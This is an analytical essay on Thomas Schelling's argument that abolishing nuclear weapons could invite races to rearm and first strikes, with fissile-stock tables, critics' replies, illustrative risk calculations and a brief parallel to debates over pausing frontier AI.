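# Breakout and rearmament as an argument against abolishing nuclear weapons, and the parallel argument about pausing AI

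## What would remain after the last nuclear weapon was dismantled

Nuclear abolition is the proposal that every state dismantle its nuclear weapons under a treaty with inspections, and that nobody build them again. A long-standing objection is that states could dismantle their weapons but might later rebuild them, because the specialists, factories and explosive material would still exist. In a serious crisis, each former nuclear power would fear that its rival had begun to rebuild, would begin rebuilding too, and might attack to make sure it finished first. If so, a world with no nuclear weapons could be more dangerous than a world with some. The American economist Thomas Schelling, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on conflict and cooperation, made the best-known version of this objection.

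A similar argument has appeared in the debate over artificial intelligence. Some people want a pause, meaning an agreed or imposed halt in the development of more capable frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day). Critics answer that computing power and better training methods would accumulate during the halt, so whoever broke it, or moved fastest when it ended, would jump ahead. The nuclear argument is much older and is based on simple facts about what a bomb needs.

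### Material rather than knowledge

Physicists worked out the principles of the bomb eighty years ago, and that knowledge cannot be erased. A bomb also needs fissile material, either plutonium or uranium with a high proportion of the isotope uranium-235. This is harder to obtain because only large, costly and specialised plants can produce it. Such plants accounted for about 80 percent of spending on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, accounted for about 4 percent.

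The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, plans its work around the same bottleneck. Its safeguards glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn material into the metal parts of a weapon if everything else were ready. The estimate is days or weeks for a state that already holds plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a usable form, and three to twelve months for one that starts from low-enriched uranium, the fuel in most power reactors.

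Inspectors count nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which they cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235). The figure allows for processing losses and is not a critical mass, the amount that will sustain a chain reaction. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) sets out to correct the misreading that it is the least a bomb could contain. The official figure is a working convention, and it is contested. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore notes that if the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of funds.

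A treaty could abolish every nuclear warhead and still leave the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from them in storage. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads, about four times the number of warheads it still has. An appendix to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium (plutonium already extracted from spent reactor fuel) at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. Assuming the uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, this military share comes to more than 55,000 of the IAEA's "significant quantities", each roughly the amount needed to make one bomb. The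 number of bombs the material could actually yield would depend on their designs.

Dismantlement would probably leave the enrichment plants as well. Enrichment also makes ordinary reactor fuel, so a ban on weapons would not by itself close any civilian plant. The same appendix lists fourteen states with significant enrichment facilities, six of which have no nuclear weapons: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. Argentina's plant shows no sign of production, and the condition of Iran's is uncertain after the Israeli and American attacks of 2025 and 2026.

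### How far off zero is

Nine states together had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's warhead estimates for each country alongside its fissile material, including civilian stocks. Most of the British and French plutonium, for instance, came from power-reactor fuel.

| State | All warheads | Of these, in military stockpiles | Highly enriched uranium (tonnes) | Separated plutonium (tonnes) |
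|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 680 | 193 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 476 | 87.8 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 14 | 3 |
| France | 370 | 290 | 29 | 105 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 23 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 190 | 6 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 6 | 0.62 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | uncertain | 0.04 |
| World, including other states | 12,187 | 9,745 | 1,240 | 565 |

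The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. The number in military stockpiles rose by about 130 during 2025. About 4,012 warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those are on high alert. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary from the Stockholm peace research institute that publishes the yearly count, forecasts that the total will also start rising in the coming years.

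New START, the last treaty that capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers, of which 700 could be deployed. The limit on spare launchers was meant to stop either side from quickly expanding its deployed force. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, and the exchange of data stopped then. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the two countries had not been without a treaty limit of this kind since 1972. If both now loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, their deployed forces could nearly double, though the same analysis calls a full upload highly unlikely.

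In 2022 the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) still named a world without nuclear weapons as their "ultimate goal". When the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "woefully insufficient" and reports that no negotiations are under way in any format. The argument against abolition is therefore not about to be tested, but it bears on what governments should aim for and how far they could safely cut their arsenals.

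### What "zero" means

People who agree on zero as a goal may not be agreeing on much. Christopher Ford, a former American envoy for nuclear non-proliferation, distinguished six possible meanings. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, asks whether zero means that:

- a handful of states keep a few weapons, which defences and the prospect of rearmament have made nearly useless;
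- weapons exist but nobody deploys them;
- no nation owns weapons, though an international body might control some;
- no weapons exist, but states keep the capacity to make them, indefinitely and on purpose;
- no weapons exist, and international bodies monitor or suppress the relevant technology so that nobody ever rebuilds;
- the world has changed so much that nobody wants such weapons any more.

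The argument from rearmament is an objection to a world in which no assembled nuclear weapon exists but states might still want one. It applies whether states deliberately keep the capacity to rebuild or inspectors try to eliminate it. Schelling doubted that the two cases would differ much in practice. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) concludes that if zero requires that no state have the means to mobilise, then "there can be no such world". The argument does not apply to a world where no state wants nuclear weapons, because none would race to rebuild them. It is also not an argument against deep cuts. Schelling thought drastic reductions made sense but objected to going all the way to zero.

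After dismantling their last nuclear weapons, states could still have latency, which is the ability to build such weapons without having any. Japan is latent because it has no bomb but owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which 8.6 tonnes are in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. Latency comes in degrees, and Schelling proposed to describe it by a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. When a government could produce them very quickly, there is almost no difference between having a bomb and not having one. Ford quotes James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, as saying in 1993 that India and Pakistan could assemble weapons within days and that the difference between this and having them assembled was "a very small distinction". Most latent states would need much longer. Ford also cites estimates from the 1990s that around forty countries were technically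 capable of building nuclear weapons.

Breakout occurs when a party to a ban, openly or secretly, stops complying and obtains what the ban forbids. A state that signed an abolition treaty and then assembled ten warheads at an undeclared site would have broken out. Reconstitution occurs when a state that gave up its nuclear weapons rebuilds them, as Russia would if it put stored plutonium back into warheads five years after the last weapon was dismantled. The same act can be both breakout and reconstitution. A former nuclear power might rebuild as the first to cheat or in response to another state's cheating, and outsiders could find it hard to tell which had happened.

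### The world that zero has to beat

Schelling asked why anyone should expect a world without nuclear weapons to be safer than one with some. He compared abolition with the stand-off between nuclear powers as it had settled down by the later Cold War. The case for that stand-off's stability depends on what an attacker could hope to destroy.

A force is survivable if it can still function after an enemy's first strike. The United States spread out its Minuteman missiles so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. Crisis stability exists when neither side would gain by striking first, even if it expects war. Two states that each keep all their bombers on a few open airfields lack it, because whichever attacks first may disarm the other by destroying its bombers on the ground. A leader who would much prefer peace could still order an attack out of fear that the other side was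 about to. Survivable forces on both sides remove that reason to attack, because striking first would not prevent a devastating reply. A government that is unsure what its enemy intends can then wait and find out.

American strategists developed the idea of strategic stability in the late 1950s, when their own bombers were badly exposed. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's nuclear thought, traces the idea to Albert Wohlstetter's paper "The Delicate Balance of Terror" and to Schelling and Morton Halperin's book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Strategists have never agreed on how to define strategic stability or on how hard it was to achieve. The United States also wanted its weapons to do more than deter a nuclear attack, since it had promised to defend places such as West Berlin against larger conventional forces. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling himself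 advised President Kennedy that any nuclear use should aim to raise the level of risk for the Soviet side as a form of bargaining, which is close to the opposite of keeping things stable.

In 2009, Schelling could point to 63 years without nuclear use in war, through crises over Berlin and Cuba and some eight wars in which one side had the bomb. He gave part of the credit to a taboo on using such weapons, which is distinct from deterrence, and luck may deserve a share too. He also wrote that no arms race was in the offing among the nuclear powers, and he did not want to trade this "nuclear quiet" for a nervous zero. The situation is less quiet now. All nine nuclear-armed states are strengthening their arsenals, and in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. These developments don't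 make zero any safer, but they do mean that a comparison drawn in 2009 makes the armed world look safer than it is today.

### When the argument surfaced

The capacity to rearm was first presented as a reassurance. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed spreading the dangerous plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could do the same. Around 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn argued similarly for keeping the industrial means to rearm, so that no state would gain by breaking out of an arms control agreement, and in 1962 Schelling published "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". The writer Jonathan Schell used the capacity to rebuild as an argument for abolition in *The Abolition* (1984), and during the 1990s analysts at the RAND Corporation, and then Michael Mazarr,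 developed versions of this argument under the name "virtual arsenals". The subject returned to mainstream policy in January 2007, when Henry Kissinger, William Perry, Sam Nunn and George Shultz, four veterans of American defence and foreign policy, called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world free of nuclear weapons. George Perkovich and James Acton followed in 2008 with a detailed study of how abolition might work, and President Obama committed the United States to the goal in Prague in April 2009. In a reply published that autumn, Schelling complained that hardly any of the new proposals addressed whether the world they aimed at would be safer.

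## Schelling's argument, premise by premise

Schelling developed his case against abolishing nuclear weapons in three essays: "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962), "Who Will Have the Bomb?" (1976) and "A world without nuclear weapons?" (2009). He feared a race to rearm in all three, but his view of the alternative to abolition changed a good deal.

### From 1962 to 2009

Around 1960, diplomats were discussing general and complete disarmament, under which states would give up nearly all their forces and an international force would keep the peace. Schelling noted in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960) that hardly anyone interested in arms control questioned this goal. He judged a weapon or a ban by whether it made striking first more attractive, and by that test fewer weapons could be worse than more. He considered a world without weapons in a 1961 study, *The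 stability of total disarmament*, and again in the 1962 essay. He argued that disarmed nations could still threaten one another with their ability to rearm, so the drafters of a treaty had to ensure that no nation could win by rearming first.

Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which the blog Isegoria excerpts in *The worst military confrontation* (2026). He wrote that the United States was nearly disarmed by 1944 standards when the Second World War began, because almost none of the munitions its forces later used existed in September 1939. This slowed the country down but did not keep it out of the war.

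By 2009 the proposal had narrowed to giving up nuclear weapons. States would keep their armies, navies and air forces, and could still fight a large war. Schelling also had a higher opinion of the alternative, which was to keep nuclear weapons. In 1960 he had written that existing military policies could not promise security from a major thermonuclear war, and that even modest improvements were welcome. In 2009 he was defending a system that had lasted six decades without such a war. He listed questions about how one would behave in a crisis, and no longer tried to design a stable disarmed world. He hoped the questions had good answers, but said he was unsure who was working on them.

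Schelling knew of only two recent pieces that discussed whether a world without nuclear weapons would be desirable. One was a paper by the political scientist Charles Glaser. The other was "The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy", a 2007 *Wall Street Journal* article by Harold Brown, a former American defence secretary, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA. Brown and Deutch argued that the goal of abolition was counterproductive even as a distant aspiration, because it would not stop other countries from seeking the bomb and might weaken a deterrent that still contributed to stability. Schelling, by contrast, accepted that the aspiration might help to motivate deep cuts, and suspected that some leaders of the movement wanted no more than that. His objection was to what would happen if abolition were achieved.

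### Having the bomb is a schedule

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. Two years later Schelling asked, "Does India have the bomb?" He thought that people who asked this wanted to know whether India had the experts, laboratories and equipment to produce a bomb if it decided to, and did not much care whether a finished one was already in storage. He compared this with asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answered that it does not really have one but could have one tomorrow if it decided today.

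This is why he preferred a schedule to a yes-or-no answer. The schedule would also give the weapons' explosive power. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs. In 2009 he guessed that India, which had already made nuclear weapons, might need a few weeks or less to produce them again, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

The whole schedule matters because a country can be ahead early and behind later. Suppose one country could have two weapons within a week of deciding to build, but only six after half a year, while another would have none for two months and then sixty after half a year. The first country would be ahead in a short crisis but far behind in a long one, so it would have a reason to force a confrontation early. A treaty can lengthen these schedules, perhaps by a lot, but Schelling did not believe that it could make rearmament impossible.

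Schelling had similar worries about weapons that still exist. Some proposals of the time would have removed warheads from their missiles and stored them elsewhere, possibly under international supervision. An attacker could then disable a weapon by hitting the missile, the warhead store or the transport between them. He called this a perverse kind of dispersal, because it gave the enemy more ways to succeed. If the warheads were dismantled, the workshops and the people who staff them would become targets too.

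### The argument in five premises

Schelling never numbered his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. No treaty can abolish the capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons.
2. In a major war, or when one looms, each government must assume that its rivals are rebuilding.
3. The first few weapons let their owner coerce its rivals or destroy their capacity to rebuild.
4. Each government therefore has strong reasons to race, and to strike first.
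5. This is worse than deterrence between states that already have nuclear weapons.

Schelling's argument applies even to governments that are not aggressive. He writes about "responsible" governments that want to protect their people, and says that even their worst options would be "in the interest of self-defense". If he is right, replacing bad leaders with decent ones would not remove the danger.

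### Whether anyone can abolish the capacity to rebuild

"Short of universal brain surgery, nothing can erase the memory of weapons", Schelling once wrote. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who credited nuclear weapons with keeping the peace, quotes the line in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*

One reply is that people give up technologies without forgetting them. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* points to the penny-farthing bicycle and the Stanley Steamer, an early steam car. Nobody disinvented either, and neither is a problem today. But people dropped those machines because better ones came along, and a government might gain far more from owning the only nuclear weapon than anyone would from owning the last penny-farthing. The comparison works only if the bomb is also nearly useless, which is a separate claim.

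Alex Bollfrass, then a disarmament researcher at the Stimson Center, answered Schelling in two parts. *Freezer Burn, Part I* (Bollfrass 2009) addresses Schelling's remark that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. Bollfrass accepts that this may be true, but argues that a cheat would have to do more than hide the material, and that only the United States and Russia ever made so much of it that inspectors could miss dozens of bombs' worth. Yet in the second part Bollfrass agrees that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm if necessary.

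Jonathan Schell, the best-known writer for abolition, also grants that the capacity to build nuclear weapons would survive it. In *Reaching Zero*, a 2010 essay for *The Nation*, Schell says the knowledge behind the bomb is impossible to confine and reports a State Department estimate that about fifty more countries could build one. So the critics mostly accept this premise. It is also fairly weak, because it would be true whether rebuilding took two weeks or five years.

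### Assuming that rivals are rebuilding

Schelling's next premise is that governments might suspect a rival of rebuilding even if nobody has started, and a government that waits for proof may get it too late. The Manhattan Project is a precedent. Its scientists feared a German bomb, and American investigators didn't find out until late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. By then the American project was almost finished, and it continued.

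An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2018) argues that the pressure to build nuclear weapons would be much greater in a war between former nuclear powers than it was in the Second World War, when few people understood what such weapons could do or how to make them. In a future war everyone would know, and each side would want to rearm first and stop the other from doing the same. Waltz expected the trouble to begin even earlier, because some states might cheat on the ban, which would give all of them a reason to cheat. As soon as one feared for its existence, he thought, there would be "a mad scramble to rearm".

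Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replies that Schelling assumes governments in a disarmed world would think as today's governments do. Nuclear powers would give up their last weapons only if they had already decided that the weapons were of little use, relations between the United States and Russia had greatly improved, and there was a way to respond quickly to violations with conventional forces. Governments in that position would be slower to suspect a rival of rearming, and less alarmed if one did rearm.

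The German political scientist Harald Müller (2013) makes a broader objection to both Waltz and Schelling in *Icons Off the Mark*, an article in the *Nonproliferation Review*. He argues that they apply lessons from past rivalries to a different future as if the inference could not go wrong. Schelling commented on the article before publication. Müller later wrote about Schelling alone in a chapter, *Icon off the mark* (2017). Müller thinks that as the great powers moved towards very low numbers of nuclear weapons, they would gain a larger stake in order and might come to manage security together.

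Bollfrass and Müller are right that a world at zero would not be the present world minus its warheads. Their reply is most convincing for the first years after abolition, when the governments that signed the treaty, or their close successors, are still in office. But abolition has to last, and friendly relations can break down within a decade, while the physics and uranium needed to build weapons will remain. Schelling asked what other nations would do if a political party, in the United States or elsewhere, campaigned on leaving the treaty. The better relations that made abolition possible don't settle that question, because the party might win after those relations had broken down.

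### What the first few bombs could do

Schelling imagined a major war, or the approach of one, with several countries frantically rebuilding. One of them finishes first. He saw three main things that it might do:

- It uses its first weapons on its enemies' rebuilding sites while continuing to build more, and demands surrender.
- It threatens a nuclear attack unless its enemies stop rebuilding and let its inspectors, or saboteurs, search freely for scientists, laboratories and hidden material.
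- It attacks the enemy's leadership and demands surrender.

Schelling added that he could think of worse. Forced inspection has a precedent of sorts in speculation about 1945. If Germany had still been fighting that summer, the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on Berlin and demanded that American teams be free to find and destroy the German nuclear establishment.

Bollfrass rejects the assumption that a handful of bombs can rule the world. Drawing on Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear strategy, Bollfrass argues that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that this does not win wars. In the American Civil War, Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, the Confederate capital, but the fighting ended only when Union troops had surrounded the Confederate armies. A few bombs would do little against a large army in the field.

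This is a good objection to the surrender demands. A country with ten million soldiers and three ruined cities might well fight on, as several did in the 1940s. It is a weaker objection to attacks on rebuilding sites. If there are only a few sites and the attacker knows where they are, three bombs could be enough, and might even be more than it needs. *Arms and Influence* notes that ordinary explosives, commandos or saboteurs could also destroy nuclear facilities. That makes the sites easier to attack, but it also means the first bombs would add less to what an attacker could already do.

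The one real case of a country holding the only nuclear weapons does not fit the scenarios well. The United States had a monopoly from 1945 to 1949. It neither attacked the Soviet bomb programme nor threatened to attack unless the programme stopped, and the monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Some people did want the United States to strike. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, says that if the usual assumptions of game theory held strictly, nuclear adversaries would almost certainly fight, as the mathematician John von Neumann expected. Field argues that Schelling's best insights depended on recognising the limits of such reasoning, so it is a little odd that Schelling relies on something close to it when he considers a world without nuclear weapons. The American monopoly is only a partial test, though, because the two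 countries were not at war and American officials thought they had several more years before the Soviet Union caught up.

### The taboo

A government that won the race might still refuse to use its weapons. Schelling took such restraint very seriously, and his 2005 Nobel lecture traced how a taboo against nuclear use had grown up, often against the wishes of American leaders. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling read this as an attempt to change attitudes rather than a policy decision. The United States also shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan, surely as a threat to China, but never had to decide whether to fire it. Schelling thought that if the United States had let China conquer the island with those weapons unused, the taboo would have been "engraved" in granite.

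Schell suggested that if governments could develop a tradition of not using nuclear weapons, they might also develop one of not possessing them, and come to treat any attempt to build one as a crime against humanity. His precedent was the abolition of slavery. Restoring slavery is still possible in practice, but hardly any government would now do it.

Schelling had already given a reason to doubt Schell's new taboo in "Who Will Have the Bomb?". He argued that any government willing to use nuclear weapons would acquire them if it could, because "no inhibition on mere possession could survive a decision to use them". So a taboo on possession would be only as strong as the existing taboo on use. But the essay also offers abolitionists some support. Schelling wrote that the less useful nuclear weapons seem, the stronger the case against acquiring them. If the taboo on use held firm in a world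 without nuclear weapons, governments would have less reason to race to rearm.

Schelling believed that the taboo had restrained armed governments through wars in Korea, Vietnam, the Falklands and Afghanistan, yet he expected governments to use or threaten to use their first weapons almost immediately if they rearmed after abolition. He did not resolve this tension. The best defence of his position is that armed governments lost little by waiting in those wars. An American president who left the arsenal unused in Vietnam still had it the next day, whereas a leader who had just won a rebuilding race would know that the advantage might last a week. Nor did any of those wars threaten the survival of the nuclear-armed side. These differences make it reasonable to expect a weaker taboo after abolition, but not to leave the taboo out of the argument. Schelling called it an asset and said in his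 Nobel lecture that it was "not guaranteed to survive".

### From racing to striking first

Schelling modelled the race to rearm on the summer of 1914. The European powers mobilised large reserve armies by rail. A country took the same steps to defend itself as it would to attack, and stopping the trains once they were running was dangerous. In a world without nuclear weapons, a government reopening a weapons workshop as a precaution would look just like one preparing to win a war. Disarmament does remove one reason to strike, because there would be no weapons to target, but Schelling expected the rebuilding sites to become targets instead. In 2009 he wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" in a world where a dozen or more countries had plans for rapid mobilisation, target lists covering each other's nuclear facilities, and regular drills.

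Bollfrass thinks this skips a stage. Having a plan to rearm does not make carrying it out irresistible, and a government would weigh the drawbacks first. If one country openly seized material from a safeguarded plant, others might stop it with conventional forces, or they might rearm as well. If they rearmed, Bollfrass says, they would do so to deter rather than coerce, and the world would be no worse off than it is now. Schell agrees that deterrence would not vanish at zero weapons, because the knowledge that lets a cheat rearm also lets everyone else respond in kind. Safety would therefore not drop suddenly between a few hundred weapons and none.

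Schelling suggested that states might deter each other from rearming by making it known that they would promptly match any rearmament. He also thought that two sides caught in a race "might, just might" negotiate a crash rearmament agreement. Each would build a small arsenal, just large enough to deter, and the inspectors who had been checking disarmament would make sure neither side built more. The idea makes some sense, because the inspectors would already be in place and both governments would prefer an even result to a gamble on finishing first. But they would have to agree while they were frightened and while one of them was probably ahead, and the leader would have to give up its lead.

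The return to something like today's world that Bollfrass describes also depends on the late starters being able to finish building their weapons. The result may then be a new balance of deterrence, but it will not be if the first country to finish can stop the others. Schelling noted that "reciprocation" could simply mean hurrying to get one weapon and using it on the enemy's facilities.

### Compared with deterrence

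Schelling concludes that all this is worse than what we have. His critics reply that what we have is also dangerous, and that he gives this little weight. Müller charges him and Waltz with framing the historical record in a way that favors deterrence. General Lee Butler commanded American strategic nuclear forces and later became a fierce critic of deterrence. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Extortionist's Doctrine* contrasts Schelling's confidence with Butler's charge that deterrence relies on infallible judgement. Whether deterrence kept the peace in the past is also disputed. Bollfrass cites an account by Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that makes no mention of nuclear deterrence in explaining why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other.

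The comparison depends on the yearly chance of nuclear war under deterrence and the chance that a major crisis in a world without nuclear weapons would lead to a race to rearm and end in nuclear use. Nobody knows either probability. Suppose that a world without nuclear weapons has one such crisis every 25 years, or two in half a century, and that the risks are independent.

| World | Assumed risk | Chance of nuclear war within 50 years |
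|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 0.1% per year | 5% |
| Deterrence | 1% per year | 39% |
| Zero | 10% per major crisis | 19% |
| Zero | 50% per major crisis | 75% |

If deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, zero is safer as long as fewer than about 22 percent of crises end in nuclear use. If that chance is 0.1 percent, the threshold drops to 2.5 percent. Someone who thinks a crisis at zero has a 10 percent chance of going nuclear should therefore favour abolition in the first case and oppose it in the second. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that Schelling could be right about every feature of the nervous world he describes and still be wrong to prefer deterrence.

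We cannot tell from history which yearly figure is right. The world has gone 81 years since Nagasaki without another nuclear attack. The chance of such a run is about 92 percent if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, and about 44 percent if it is 1 percent, so the evidence supports the lower figure by only about two to one. In *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons, Part I*, Wilson counts events instead of years and finds perhaps fifteen or twenty, even with the nuclear crises included, which is very little evidence to base a doctrine on. Wilson nevertheless concludes, in *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons, Part IV*, that deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run. Any constant yearly risk eventually adds up to near certainty, but it matters a lot whether that takes a century or several millennia. Confident predictions have also failed before. Schelling liked to recall that in 1960 the novelist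 C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers drastically cut their arsenals.

There is no record of how often crises would occur in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, so the assumption of one every 25 years could be badly wrong. Schelling's own work gives a reason to think that rate is too high. He wrote in *Arms and Influence* that a canoe can be safer than a rowing boat if it makes the passengers more careful. Similarly, governments might avoid quarrels if they knew that any quarrel could set off a race to rebuild nuclear weapons. But they might also fight more often, if the fear of nuclear war is what has kept the great powers from attacking each other since 1945.

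The table also treats all nuclear wars as equally destructive, which biases it against zero. A war today could begin with thousands of warheads, while a war at zero would begin with a few. If the first kind were ten times as destructive, a deterrence risk of 0.1 percent a year would do as much expected damage as a 25 percent risk in each crisis at zero. With a deterrence risk of 1 percent a year, zero would come out ahead even if every crisis ended in nuclear use. This adjustment assumes that the rebuilding race stops early, and it leaves out the conventional war that set off the race. Schelling said the conventional war worried him most. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, nearly all of them without nuclear weapons, and any increase in the risk of another war on that scale would also count against abolition.

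## Why a race to rebuild might reward striking first

Two governments racing to rebuild nuclear weapons might finish at about the same time and go back to deterring each other. The race gives either one a reason to strike first only if a small lead is worth a great deal, the lead will soon disappear, and an attack could make it last. Herman Kahn and several later strategists thought a race starting from zero could easily meet these conditions.

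### A few weapons against none

Kahn argued that the importance of a treaty violation depends on how large it is relative to the forces other states keep. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a state secretly keeps twenty nuclear weapons after signing a treaty. If the treaty lets its rival keep a thousand, the hidden weapons equal 2 percent of the rival's force and barely matter. If the treaty bans nuclear weapons and every other state complies, those twenty are the only ones in the world. Ford quotes Kahn's rule that others can correct a violation only if its military effect is "small in percentage terms". Kahn concluded that deterrence might be more stable when arsenals were not extremely small.

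Kahn also expected cheating. In 1960 he claimed that the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain could easily hide hundreds of bombs, and that the cheat would have an "incredible advantage" if the arms race resumed (extracted in John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn*, 2010). He was writing before any treaty had sent inspectors into missile bases, so he may have overrated how much a state could hide. But even a few hidden bombs would matter if other states had none. In an essay for *The New Atlantis*, Ford (2010) applies this point to a standard American test of arms control, under which inspectors need to catch only violations large enough to upset the military balance. Inspectors can miss a few weapons and still meet that standard when arsenals are large, but after abolition a single hidden weapon might be enough to fail it.

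Charles Glaser discusses this problem in "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited", a chapter of Michael May's collection *Rebuilding the NPT Consensus* (2008). Some supporters of abolition hope that uncertainty will deter cheating, since a state planning a breakout could never be sure that its rival had not hidden weapons too. Glaser doubts that any government would rely on this for its security. A government that feared its rival would worry that the rival might bet that it had no hidden weapons, and be right.

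Glaser thinks small arsenals of a few hundred weapons or fewer would be more robust than zero, but they have a similar weakness. A state with thousands of weapons can leave some exposed because an enemy would gain little by destroying them. In a small arsenal, the exposed weapons may be a large share of the total, which gives an enemy more reason to attack. This danger grows as arsenals shrink, so small forces have to be highly survivable to offset it.

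He also argues that zero would strain good relations. When a few weapons could decide everything, governments would have to treat even a minor quarrel as a possible warning. He adds that if relations were so good that nobody worried about this, there would be little risk of nuclear war for abolition to remove. But not every nuclear danger comes from hostile governments. Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, lists accidents, false warnings and theft by terrorists among the reasons people give for disarming. Good relations between Washington and Moscow would not remove any of these dangers.

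### Taking land before the victim can rearm

A state could also gain by moving first without using a nuclear weapon. Kenneth Waltz revived a Cold War scenario called the "Hamburg grab", in which an attacker seizes territory before its victim can mobilise. By the time the victim has rebuilt its nuclear weapons, the attacker is dug in, and the victim must decide whether one lost city is worth a nuclear war. Specialists at the American weapons laboratories told Ford of a similar worry, that an attacker could plan a short war that would be over before its victim finished rebuilding.

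Existing nuclear arsenals do not reliably prevent conventional attacks. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Britain retook them with ships and troops. But the Falklands are remote and thinly populated, and few people expected Britain to use nuclear weapons over them. If nuclear weapons were abolished, an attacker could try to seize something much larger, knowing that its victim could not respond with nuclear weapons for weeks or months. The obvious protection is a conventional army strong enough to hold out that long, which only some states could afford.

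### A worked race

An example shows when a head start would let one state disarm another. The numbers are invented, and real rebuilding times vary widely. State A decides to rebuild, and needs 90 days to make its first nuclear weapon and a week to make each one after that. State B notices and starts 30 days later, at the same pace. A finishes weapons on days 90, 97, 104, 111 and 118, and B finishes its first on day 120, so A has five weapons before B has one. Assume that A knows where B's rebuilding sites are, and that each weapon has an 80% chance of destroying its target.

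Suppose B has three sites, any one of which could do all the rebuilding. A must then destroy all three. With its five weapons, A can aim two at each of two sites and one at the third. The probability that two weapons aimed at the same site both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the chance of destroying all three sites is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.8, or about 0.74. If B has twelve such sites, A cannot destroy them all, because five weapons can destroy at most five sites.

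Now suppose that one of B's sites stores the fissile material, another assembles the weapons, and B needs both. A can aim all five weapons at one site, and the chance that all five fail is only about three in 10,000.

The table shows what happens if B starts sooner or later. A strikes with everything it has just before B's first weapon is ready.

| B starts after | A's weapons by then | Chance of stopping B: three interchangeable sites | Twelve interchangeable sites | Several sites, all needed |
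|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2 | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| 30 days | 5 | 74% | 0% | over 99.9% |
| 60 days | 9 | 98% | 0% | over 99.9% |
| 90 days | 13 | over 99% | 8% | over 99.9% |

Stability therefore depends on whether the sites can substitute for one another or are all needed. Having twelve workshops does not help if they all draw on a single plutonium store, because destroying the store would stop them all. Ford argues that real rebuilding programmes would have many such "showstopper" targets. To put a warhead back on a submarine, for instance, a state must reassemble the warhead, restore the missile, join the two, load the submarine and get it out of port. An attacker could interrupt the sequence at any point. The United States has also been merging its weapons plants since the Cold War, and Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, warns that this would make a rebuilding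 programme easier to cripple. Proposals to bury and disperse the sites are meant to solve this problem.

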